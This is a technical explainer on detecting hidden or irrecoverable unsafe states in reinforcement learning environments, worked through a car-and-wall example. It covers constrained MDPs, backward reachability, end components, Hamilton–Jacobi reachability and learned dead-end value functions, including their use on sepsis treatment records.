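# Detecting hidden unsafe states in reinforcement learning environments and keeping agents out of them

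## What makes a state unsafe when nothing marks it as dangerous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, an industrial plant), receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Some environments contain states that the agent must never enter, such as a walking robot falling over or a turbine vibrating until it breaks. An engineer can usually list these failure states beforehand. Hidden unsafe states, which look ordinary and break no stated rule, are much harder to list.

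The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states), a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

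Two functions summarise how good things are in the long run. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the best achievable values. When each action has a single outcome $s'$, they satisfy the Bellman equation,

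$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

and an agent that knows $Q^*$ acts optimally by taking the action with the highest number.

### A car and a wall

A car is $d$ cells from a wall and has speed $v$, a whole number from 0 to 3. In each step it changes $v$ by −1, 0 or +1, without leaving that range, and then moves $v$ cells towards the wall. It crashes if $d$ falls below 0. The state is the pair $(d, v)$, and the reward is the number of cells moved, so driving faster earns more reward per step.

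At $d=0$, $v=2$, the car has not crashed or broken any rule, but every action now leads to a crash. Braking cuts its speed to 1 and moves it one cell, to $d=-1$; holding its speed takes it to $d=-2$, and accelerating takes it to $d=-3$. At $d=0$, $v=1$, by contrast, the car can brake to a standstill and stay there forever. The car made its mistake one step earlier, at $(2,2)$, when it held its speed and moved to $(0,2)$ instead of braking to $(1,1)$ and then stopping. The reward for that step counted two cells of progress and did not reflect the mistake.

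### Costs and thresholds

Many researchers keep safety out of the reward altogether. They use a constrained MDP, which adds a second signal, the cost, that the environment emits when the agent breaks a safety rule. In the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes from Altman's 1999 book on the subject, the agent maximises its expected discounted reward $J_r(\pi)$ while its expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$ stays within a threshold, here written $\kappa$. Algorithms usually solve this by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost:

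$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - \kappa).$$

The price rises while the policy overspends and falls when it has room to spare.

As *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, the constraint only limits the expected cost, an average over many episodes (runs from start to finish), and does not prohibit individual violations. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a threshold of 0.05 (ignoring discounting) permits one crash in twenty drives. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the threshold to zero for this reason, but only for the finished policy, because it assumes that training takes place in simulation, where crashes do no harm.

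Even a threshold of zero doesn't change when the agent incurs the cost. The cost at $(0,2)$ is zero, and the agent incurs a cost only when it crashes, one step after the decision that caused the crash.

### Three ways to be hidden

The state $(0,2)$ is hidden because failure is certain but has not happened yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) define such states for environments without randomness in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Let $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the states that an engineer has declared to be violations. A state $s$ is irrecoverable if it is not in $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ but every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ from $s$ eventually leads into $S_{\text{unsafe}}$. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too fast and too close to stop. They ask the engineer to specify only the violations, because identifying the irrecoverable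 states would require knowing how the system moves.

An unsafe state can still give a high reward. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) built a toy model of a gas turbine in which more fuel brings more power but also a "humming" that can damage the machine. Any reward below −1 counts as fatal. If the agent holds the fuel at its maximum of 0.95, the humming nearly doubles each step, rising from 0.19 to 2.48 after four steps. The reward at that point is still 3.4, which is close to the best possible and about three times the optimal policy's average of 1.166. But no choice of actions can now avoid a fatal reward. Even if the agent cuts the fuel as fast as the rules allow, the next three rewards are about 2.5, 0.7 and −3.2.

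Researchers have never agreed on a name for such a state. Hans and colleagues called it "supercritical". Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call it "unviable", after a branch of control theory called viability theory. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the robotics term "inevitable collision state", and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses both "unrecoverable" and "dead end". Papers also differ on what "safe" means. For Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, a car rolling down a slope that its engine is too weak to climb is unviable but still safe, because it has not crashed yet, whereas Thomas and colleagues would call the same car unsafe.

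When outcomes are random, the definitions also no longer cover the same states. Suppose the car's brakes fail one time in a hundred. From $(1,2)$ the car must brake successfully twice to stop, so it avoids failure with probability 0.99², about 98%. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical when no policy can guarantee that failure never occurs, which makes $(1,2)$ supercritical. Eisele and colleagues count a state as safe if some policy avoids failure with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a finite horizon, so $(1,2)$ is safe when $\delta = 0.05$.

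A state can also be hidden because the stated rule leaves it out. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, introduced the term "hidden unsafe states" for system states that are unsafe although the constraints classify them as safe. They considered constraints that were correct until the environment changed or the system was damaged, and they trained a second component to catch what the constraints miss. Suppose the car has a monitor that correctly flags $(0,2)$ and passes $(1,2)$, but the brakes later wear until they respond one step late. From $(1,2)$, the car now moves two cells before it slows, and it crashes, although the monitor still passes that state. A rule can also be incomplete from the start. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, note that writing a cost function requires anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour, which designers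 often cannot do.

Finally, the agent's observations may not show the danger, even when the rule is correct. If the speedometer breaks, the car observes only $d=0$ and cannot distinguish the survivable state $(0,1)$ from the hopeless $(0,2)$. An agent with a memory can solve the problem in this case by working out the speed from two successive positions. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates the problem on a real robot arm, which held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both infrared and colour cameras, but failed 85% of the time with colour images alone.

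Information can also be lost after the camera records it. Robots that learn from images first compress each image into a short code, which may leave out the detail that makes an action dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests for this with pairs of scenes in which the ball, goal and action match and only the position of a block differs, making the action harmless in one scene and dangerous in the other. In two of the three encodings it compares, almost every safe transition shared its region of the code with a hazardous one.

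These cases need different fixes. With enough computation, anyone who has the car's rules can work out that $(0,2)$ is lost. But no amount of computation will reveal worn brakes if they aren't included in the rules, and even a perfect list of dangerous speeds is little use to an agent that can't tell how fast it is going.

### Why a penalty on crashes teaches late

The obvious remedy is to subtract something large from the reward whenever the car crashes. In principle this works, and the penalty need not even be very large. Suppose a crash follows at most $H$ steps after an unsafe action, and the agent then receives $-C$ at every step for ever. Thomas and colleagues prove that any

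$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

gives every unsafe action a lower $Q^*$ than every safe one. In the car example rewards run from 0 to 3. The slowest disaster takes three steps (accelerate from $(5,2)$ to $(2,3)$, brake to $(0,2)$, crash), so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty just above 1.1 per step is enough. An agent that had $Q^*$ would never hold its speed at $(2,2)$.

But the agent has to learn $Q^*$, and it can learn about the danger only by crashing. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, starts them all at zero, and after each step moves the entry $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If, to isolate the effect, all rewards are zero except the crash penalty, the first crash out of $(0,2)$ lowers one of that state's three entries. Because the update takes the maximum over actions, the state's value stays at zero until the car has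 crashed by braking, by holding its speed and by accelerating. Even then, the entries for $(2,2)$, where the car makes its mistake, are unchanged. The entry for holding speed there falls only when the car next does so, which takes it into $(0,2)$ and a fourth crash. Replaying stored transitions would prevent the fourth crash, and a neural network that generalises between similar states might prevent more, but neither would prevent the first.

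Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent, one that learns without a model of what its actions do, will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action or a similar one. They also found that trying it once was not enough. In three Atari games, they designated certain outcomes as catastrophic, had a human block them at first, and then relied only on penalties to deter the agent. In two of the games, the penalty exceeded the most the agent could earn in an episode. The rate of catastrophes fell but did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three.

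In Pong the cause was forgetting, which *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had described a year earlier. A deep Q-network trains on a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent behaves well, its old crashes drop out of the buffer, the network stops learning from them, and the policy can drift back. Lipton and colleagues added a separate network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within $k$ steps and penalises the agent for entering such states. This helped only when $k$ was large enough. With a small $k$, the warning came only in states where the catastrophe was already inevitable. For the car, that would mean the first warning came at $(0,2)$.

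Both experiments are old, and the Atari study was easier in one respect because Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the agent could still avert at the last moment. They excluded losing a point in Pong because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames before the loss. In more recent work, Eisele and colleagues let the agent make its mistakes in a learned model of the environment. They report at least a hundredfold fewer failures during training than established methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. Their algorithm starts with a declared set of failure states and some initial data from the environment. Agents therefore learn about danger late when they rely on the crash signal alone, and they can avoid much of this problem if they have other information.

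### What else there is to go on

One source of evidence is the environment's transition rules, when someone has written them down. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) works with a finite set of states and a known list of possible successors for each action, and labels a state unsafe when no policy can guarantee avoiding the failure states. For the car, this means checking at most a few dozen pairs $(d, v)$. The labels are exact, but only for the transition rules and failure states supplied.

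Recorded transitions, the log of which state followed which action, require no written rules. They can also contradict the rules. If the car with worn brakes crashes from $(1,2)$, the log records the crash whatever the monitor reports. But irrecoverability is hard to establish from logs, because the definition covers every possible sequence of actions and a log holds only those that somebody tried. A crash two steps after $(2,2)$ does not prove that $(2,2)$ is a dead end, because the driver may just have failed to brake.

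Learned values try to close that gap by estimating the best outcome still available. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes one such measure. Let $h(s)$ be a number that is positive when a state is a violation and zero or less when it is not, and define

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t),$$

the worst moment on the best possible course from $s$. For the car, let $h = -d$. At $(0,1)$ and at $(0,2)$ alike $h$ is 0, so both pass as safe for now. But $V_h^*$ is 0 at $(0,1)$ and 1 at $(0,2)$, since even the hardest braking leaves the second car one cell inside the wall. In larger problems a neural network has to estimate this number from data, and here an error of one cell would be enough to pass $(0,2)$ as safe.

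## How are irrecoverable states computed when the environment's rules are known?

If an engineer has written down the transition rules and the number of states is finite, a computer can find every irrecoverable state by working backwards from the failures. It keeps a set $W$ of lost states and enlarges it in rounds:

1. Put every failure state into $W$.
2. Go through the states outside $W$, and add each one whose actions all lead into $W$.
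3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The states outside $W$ form the safe set. Each has at least one action that leads to a state in the safe set (otherwise the last round would have added it to $W$), so an agent that starts in the set and always picks such an action never fails. The irrecoverable states are the states in $W$ that were not declared as failures.

### The car in full

Suppose the car starts at most five cells from the wall. It cannot reverse, so $d$ ranges from 0 to 5 before a crash. With four possible speeds, there are 24 non-crash states. The crash states, where $d<0$, go into $W$ at the start.

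The first round adds the states from which the car hits the wall even if it brakes. A moving car that brakes still covers $v-1$ cells, so these are the states with $d < v-1$, namely $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$.

Round two adds $(2,3)$. Braking there takes the car to $(0,2)$, which is now in $W$, holding its speed takes it into the wall, and it cannot accelerate because it is already at top speed. Every state still outside $W$ has a safe action. For example, $(1,2)$ can brake to $(0,1)$, and $(3,3)$ can brake to $(1,2)$.

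In round three, a state can join $W$ only if one of its actions leads to $(2,3)$, the state added in round two. Holding speed in $(5,3)$ leads there, as does accelerating in $(5,2)$. But braking leads from $(5,3)$ to $(3,2)$ and from $(5,2)$ to $(4,1)$, which are both outside $W$, so no state joins and the algorithm stops. The table gives the round in which each state joined $W$.

| | $d=0$ | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ | $d=5$ |
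|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v=0$ | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| $v=1$ | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| $v=2$ | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| $v=3$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe |

A car braking as hard as possible from speed $v$ travels $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots = v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stops, so its state is irrecoverable exactly when $d < v(v-1)/2$.

The result also shows which actions are mistakes, without crashing a car. Besides the one at $(2,2)$, accelerating at $(5,2)$ is a mistake, though the car may brake or hold its speed there.

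Control theorists usually run the computation from the safe side. In the version that *Safety Control with Preview Automaton* (2019) gives, $\Omega_0$ contains every state that is not a failure, and

$$\Omega_{k+1} = \{\, s \in \Omega_0 : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \Omega_k \,\}.$$

The sets shrink until $\Omega_{k+1} = \Omega_k$. This final set is the maximal controlled-invariant set, the largest set in which the agent can always choose an action that keeps it there. It is unique because the union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled invariant, as *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) points out. The same paper explains that $\Omega_k$ contains the states from which the agent can survive at least $k$ steps. If the computation stops early, the set therefore still includes states from which failure is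 unavoidable. For example, the car's $\Omega_1$ includes $(2,3)$, from which the car can survive only one step.

The computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions, according to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018). One way to achieve this is to keep, for each state, a count of the actions that do not yet lead into $W$. A state joins $W$ when its count reaches zero. When a state joins, the program follows the transitions into it backwards and lowers its predecessors' counts, so it handles each transition only once.

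### When outcomes are random

Suppose again that the brakes fail one time in a hundred, in which case the car keeps its speed. The strictest way to extend the algorithm is to count an action as safe only if every outcome with a positive probability lies in the safe set, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does. The backward algorithm then adds a state to $W$ when each of the state's actions has at least one possible outcome in $W$.

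For the car, this is too restrictive to be useful. Braking at $(0,1)$ might fail, so $(0,1)$ enters $W$ in round one. Braking at $(1,1)$ might fail and leave the car at $(0,1)$, so $(1,1)$ enters in round two, and so on until $W$ contains every state in which the car is moving. The safe set shrinks to the six standstill states, and the car may never drive off.

The usual remedy is to compute a probability for each state instead of a yes or no. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define $V_{\min}(s)$ as the lowest probability of ever reaching a failure state from $s$ that any policy can achieve. It satisfies

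$$V_{\min}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure state},\\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting with 1 at the failure states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applying the right-hand side to all states. After $k$ passes, the value at $s$ is the lowest achievable probability of failing within $k$ steps. At $(1,2)$, the first pass gives 0.01, the chance that the brakes fail immediately. The second pass adds the chance that they fail at $(0,1)$, which gives $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0199$, and later passes don't change this value. The same procedure gives about 1.0% at $(2,2)$, 3.0% at $(3,3)$ and 100% at $(0,2)$. At $(5,1)$ the result is only $10^{-12}$, because the brakes would have to fail six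 times in a row, yet the strict algorithm puts $(5,1)$ in the same set as $(0,2)$. Shields for random environments use these probabilities, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

When to stop is less obvious. The numbers climb towards the true values from below, so a program that stops too soon underestimates the danger. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, write that until about a decade earlier the popular model checkers (programs that verify such models automatically) had no sound stopping rule and could halt far from the right answer. A program can avoid this by also computing an upper bound and stopping when the two bounds are close. But an upper bound that starts at 1 everywhere can get stuck. At $(0,0)$ the car can stand still or drive into the wall, so the equation is $V_{\min}(0,0)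 = \min\{V_{\min}(0,0),\, 1\}$. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is the smallest solution, 0, but an upper bound that starts at 1 stays at 1.

### Groups of states in which an agent can stay

Brázdil and colleagues attribute this failure solely to the environment's end components. An end component is a set of states together with a set of actions that have no chance of taking the agent out of those states. Using only these actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

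By a theorem that Brázdil and colleagues take from earlier work, an agent following any policy eventually enters some maximal end component and never leaves it, with probability 1. To avoid failure forever, the agent must therefore settle in a component that contains no failure state. Finding those components and setting $V_{\min}$ to zero inside them lets the upper bound come down as it should.

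The car has six failure-free end components, each consisting of one standstill state and the action of staying put. No moving state belongs to one, because a moving car can never return to the cell it left. The safe set of the car with reliable brakes is much larger, because it also includes states such as $(2,2)$, where the car cannot stay but from which it can reach a standstill.

*Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) describes the basic algorithm for finding maximal end components. The algorithm treats states as points in a graph and possible transitions as arrows, then splits the graph into strongly connected groups, in which every state can reach every other. It removes any state where chance could carry the agent out of its group, along with any state from which the agent cannot avoid the removed ones, and splits what is left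 again. A group that needs no more removals is a maximal end component if it still contains a transition, and is discarded otherwise. Every environment has exactly one such decomposition, according to *INTERLEAVE* (2025), and it can be computed in polynomial time.

All of these methods need to hold the environment in memory. Brázdil and colleagues put the limit for ordinary value iteration at a few million states. Their algorithm samples paths through the environment and updates the bounds only for states on those paths. It explores only a small fraction of the states in some models but nearly all of them in others.

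### Checking only one step ahead

Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, tested a procedure that needs less computation, and their test shows how much the repeated rounds help. Their method, ViGIS, first builds a table of permitted actions for each state, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning restricted to those actions.

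The variant for known rules, ViGIS-P, computes for each state and action the probability $\hat P(c_i \mid s,a)$ that the next state violates constraint $c_i$. Each constraint has a tolerance $p_i$, and the violation measure averages the excess over the set of constraints $C$:

$$V_C(s,a) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \max\{0,\ \hat P(c_i\mid s,a) - p_i\}.$$

The table permits an action if this number is at most a threshold $\beta$. ViGIS-P checks only the next state. In the car example, it would permit holding speed at $(2,2)$ because the next state, $(0,2)$, violates no constraint, but it would then permit no action at $(0,2)$. Westley and Rens's implementation also takes a fair amount of computation, since it runs through all possible next states for every action. They count about 1.28 million operations for a 20-by-20 maze with four actions and two constraints.

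The learned variant, ViGIS-L, needs no transition rules. It explores a simulation, observes violations and updates its estimate $\hat V_C$ much as Q-learning does:

$$\hat V_C(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat V_C(s,a) + \alpha\big(W_C(s') + \eta \min_{a'} \hat V_C(s',a')\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $W_C(s')$ measures the violation in the state the agent reached, and $\eta$ discounts later violations. The last term, which ViGIS-P lacks, carries information about later violations back to earlier states.

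The difference appeared in the first environment, a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid with up to four kinds of hazard (cliffs, crime, potholes and storms). The taxi moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. With all four hazards and $\beta = 0$, ViGIS-P and ViGIS-L averaged 0.71 and 0.20 violations per trial, respectively, while a risk-averse form of Q-learning from 2003 averaged about 1.51. Ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than any of them.

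Every violation by ViGIS-P happened in the same two cells, where even the safest move had a 10% chance of ending in a hazard. Westley and Rens call these cells "safe policy dead ends". The taxi escapes nine times out of ten, so the cells are not strictly irrecoverable, but the table permits no action there. A backward pass that required certainty would have put both cells into $W$ in its first round and then ruled out moves that risked entering them. Westley and Rens instead tried different behaviour inside the cells. Choosing the least dangerous move led to fewer violations than choosing the most rewarding one. Taking no action eliminated violations, but this works only if something else then rescues the taxi.

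In the second environment, a robber steals money from a vault while a guard wanders at random. The robber's own moves always succeed, and one step of foresight was enough for both variants to finish with no violations and almost identical rewards. The third environment was the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the added rule that the cart stay within 0.5 of the centre. Its states are continuous, so Westley and Rens used only ViGIS-L, with a neural network in place of the table. It averaged 5.65 violations per trial, against 7.92 for the same kind of network without ViGIS. That is a reduction of about 28%, but far from a guarantee of no violations. The baselines were also fairly weak, and none was a current safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

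### Continuous states

The states of most robots are continuous like the cart's, so a program cannot list them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the exact method for this case, replaces the set $W$ with a function. Let $h(s)$ be the safety margin, which is negative when $s$ is a failure. (This reverses the sign of the $h$ in the previous section, which was positive for violations.) Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the equation as

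$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\,\big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. Apart from the sign, $V$ is the measure $V_h^*$ from the previous section. The equation computes it one step at a time, by taking the margin now or the smallest margin later, whichever is less. Where $V(s)$ is negative, the state is irrecoverable or already a failure.

For the car, let $h = d$ and let the motion continue past the wall. At $(2,2)$ the best action leads to $(1,1)$, so $V = \min\{2, 1\} = 1$, which means the car can stop with one cell to spare. In general, $V(d,v) = d - v(v-1)/2$, which is negative for the four states that the backward algorithm found.

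In continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, state it for a horizon $T$ as

$$0 = \min\Big\{\,h(s) - V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \nabla V \cdot f(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad V(s,T) = h(s),$$

where $f$ is now the rate at which the state changes. A solver starts at time $T$ and works backwards. Take a car that can change its speed at any rate $a$ between $-b$ and $b$. Hard braking covers a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, so over a long horizon $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. To check this, note that $d$ changes at rate $-v$ and $v$ at rate $a$, which gives $\nabla V \cdot f = -v - av/b$. The maximum is at $a = -b$, full braking, and it equals zero, as the equation requires once $V$ has stopped changing with time. A disturbance such as wind enters as an opponent: the solver takes the maximum over the agent's actions of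 the minimum over disturbances, so a state counts as safe only if the agent can survive the worst wind that the model allows.

For most systems, $V$ has no simple formula, so solvers compute it at the points of a grid. With $M$ points along each of $n$ axes, the grid has $M^n$ points. At 100 points per axis and four bytes per value, three dimensions need 4 megabytes and six need 4 terabytes. In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) stop at six dimensions because they found higher dimensions impractical on a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Their solver took 0.56 seconds for a three-dimensional problem with 100 points per axis, but 24 hours for a six-dimensional model of an underwater vehicle with only 25 points per axis. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) also puts the practical limit at six dimensions.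 The quadrotor drone model that Lee and colleagues use has 13 dimensions, so even ten points per axis would require $10^{13}$ grid points.

Faster hardware has shortened running times, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Weekly and Bayen (2026) acknowledge in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. They solve a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one graphics processor, fast enough to repeat the computation while the robot moves. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per axis and 220 milliseconds with 51. Neural networks can approximate $V$ in far more dimensions, up to 80 in the tests by Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, but the result is an estimate.

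A grid solution is also an estimate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an exact answer would need infinitely fine steps in space and time. The errors matter most at the edge of the safe set, where Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band of states as uncertain. If sets are used instead of grids, the shrinking sequence $\Omega_0, \Omega_1, \dots$ may never settle in a continuous space, according to *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017). The sets along the way are too large, as with the car's $\Omega_1$, which still contains $(2,3)$. The paper's method instead grows a set from the inside. Every set it accepts is controlled invariant, but it is not guaranteed to reach an acceptable one.

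### What the exact methods take for granted

All of these computations start from a declared failure set and a model of the transitions, and their results are only as accurate as those inputs. If a level crossing lies three cells from the wall and the failure set doesn't include stopping on it, the backward algorithm will classify $(3,0)$ as safe.

An outdated model does more damage. The car whose worn brakes respond one step late covers $v$ extra cells before it starts to slow, so if it is not already braking, it needs $v(v+1)/2$ cells to stop. This raises the number of lost states from four to ten of the 24. The safe set computed from the old rules still contains the six newly lost states, including $(2,2)$ and everything from $(3,3)$ to $(5,3)$. Weekly and Bayen want to recompute the set on board as conditions change, for instance when the road becomes slippery. That would help with changes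 the robot can measure, but they have not yet tested it as a safety filter on a robot whose dynamics shift during a task.

Rare events are the hardest part of a model to learn correctly from observation. The strict safe set and the end components depend only on which transitions are possible, so computing them doesn't require exact probabilities, but missing a single transition can change the result. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the agent must keep returning to certain states forever, and proves that the number of samples needed for each state and action must grow in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the probabilities of certain transitions. If brakes fail one time in a hundred, there is about a 60% chance that fifty tests in any one state will show no failure.

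## How does an agent learn which states are dead ends?

An agent that isn't given the transition rules can estimate from experience which states are dead ends. It learns a second value function, separate from the one for its task, that counts only bad endings. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to speed up learning in environments with many dead ends, where an agent may keep acting for many steps after a bad ending has become unavoidable.

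### A value function that counts bad endings

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two of the same researchers, give the details. The agent receives −1 when it enters an undesired final state and 0 at every other step, without discounting. An episode's return is then −1 if it ends badly and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected return is minus the probability of a bad ending. Call the new function $Q_D$ and its reward $r_D$. The optimal values satisfy

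$$Q_D^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_D(s') + \max_{a'} Q_D^*(s',a')\,\big],$$

where final states have value 0. The number $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of a bad ending that the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. (It is the $V_{\min}$ of the previous section, averaged over the states to which $a$ may lead.) A state is a dead end exactly when $Q_D^*$ is −1 for all its actions.

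Discounting would make this interpretation wrong. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure twenty steps away would score −0.12, the same as a 12% chance of failing immediately.

The agent learns $Q_D$ by ordinary Q-learning and starts every entry at 0, so it treats each action as harmless until experience shows otherwise. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call this a "presumption of innocence". The agent therefore still has to fail to learn, just as it does with a plain crash penalty.

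### A cap on risky actions

The 2019 method uses $Q_D$ to limit how often the agent tries each action. The limit comes from a rule called security: if an action leads to a dead end or a bad ending with probability at least $\lambda$, the agent should choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$.

The agent can't apply this rule directly, because it doesn't know which states are dead ends. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, prove that $Q_D$ is enough. They split the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ into three parts, which add up to $-Q_D^*$:

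$$P_D + F_D + M_D = -Q_D^*.$$

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the next state is a dead end, and $F_D$ the probability that it is a bad ending. $M_D$ is the probability that the agent lands somewhere still survivable and fails later despite acting as safely as possible. Since $M_D$ can't be negative, $P_D + F_D \ge \lambda$ implies $-Q_D^* \ge \lambda$, and therefore $1 + Q_D^* \le 1-\lambda$. An agent whose policy satisfies

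$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

thus obeys the security rule for every $\lambda$ at once.

Suppose an action has a 30% chance of entering a dead end and otherwise leads to a state with no further risk. Then $Q_D^* = -0.3$, and the agent may choose the action at most 70% of the time. If the other 70% instead led to states with a 10% risk of their own, $Q_D^*$ would be $-0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = -0.37$ and the cap would be 63%.

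These limits are generous. An agent that takes this action 70% of the time, the most the cap allows, enters a dead end through it on $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of its visits. Even if all its other choices are safe, it has about a 9% chance of getting through ten such states without entering a dead end. The cap makes exploration less wasteful, but an agent that follows it can still fail often.

No policy can respect the caps in a state where they sum to less than 1, because the probabilities of the available actions must sum to 1. For example, if a state offers only two actions, with risks of 80% and 90%, the caps are 0.2 and 0.1. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's exploration policy, the secured random walk, divides each cap by the sum of all of them. It would choose these two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, more than three times the caps. The walk satisfies the rule only where the caps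 sum to at least 1, although Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri state that it always does.

The method sped up learning in a game where the agent must cross a narrow bridge and any step off it starts a fall of random length. Ordinary Q-learning, with three standard ways of exploring, could need millions of episodes on bridges of length 11 to 15. With the secured random walk, the agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in under 3,000 episodes. Fatemi and colleagues also tested the method in 2019 on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game.

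### Dead ends in intensive care

Two years later, Fatemi and colleagues turned to a setting where an agent can't explore. They used hospital records to look for states in which patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) will die whatever the doctors do. They aimed to identify treatments to avoid, which is easier than finding the best treatment.

One network, the D-network, estimates $Q_D$, with death as the bad ending. A second, the R-network, estimates $Q_R$. The reward for $Q_R$ is +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so its optimal value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. The counterpart of a dead end is a rescue state, from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery. A patient in a rescue state can still die if the doctors choose the wrong treatments.

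Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag only when both $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ cross a threshold, because the networks that estimate these values make errors. If every stay ends in death or recovery, the best chance of recovery is one minus the lowest chance of death, so an exact $Q_R$ would add no information to an exact $Q_D$.

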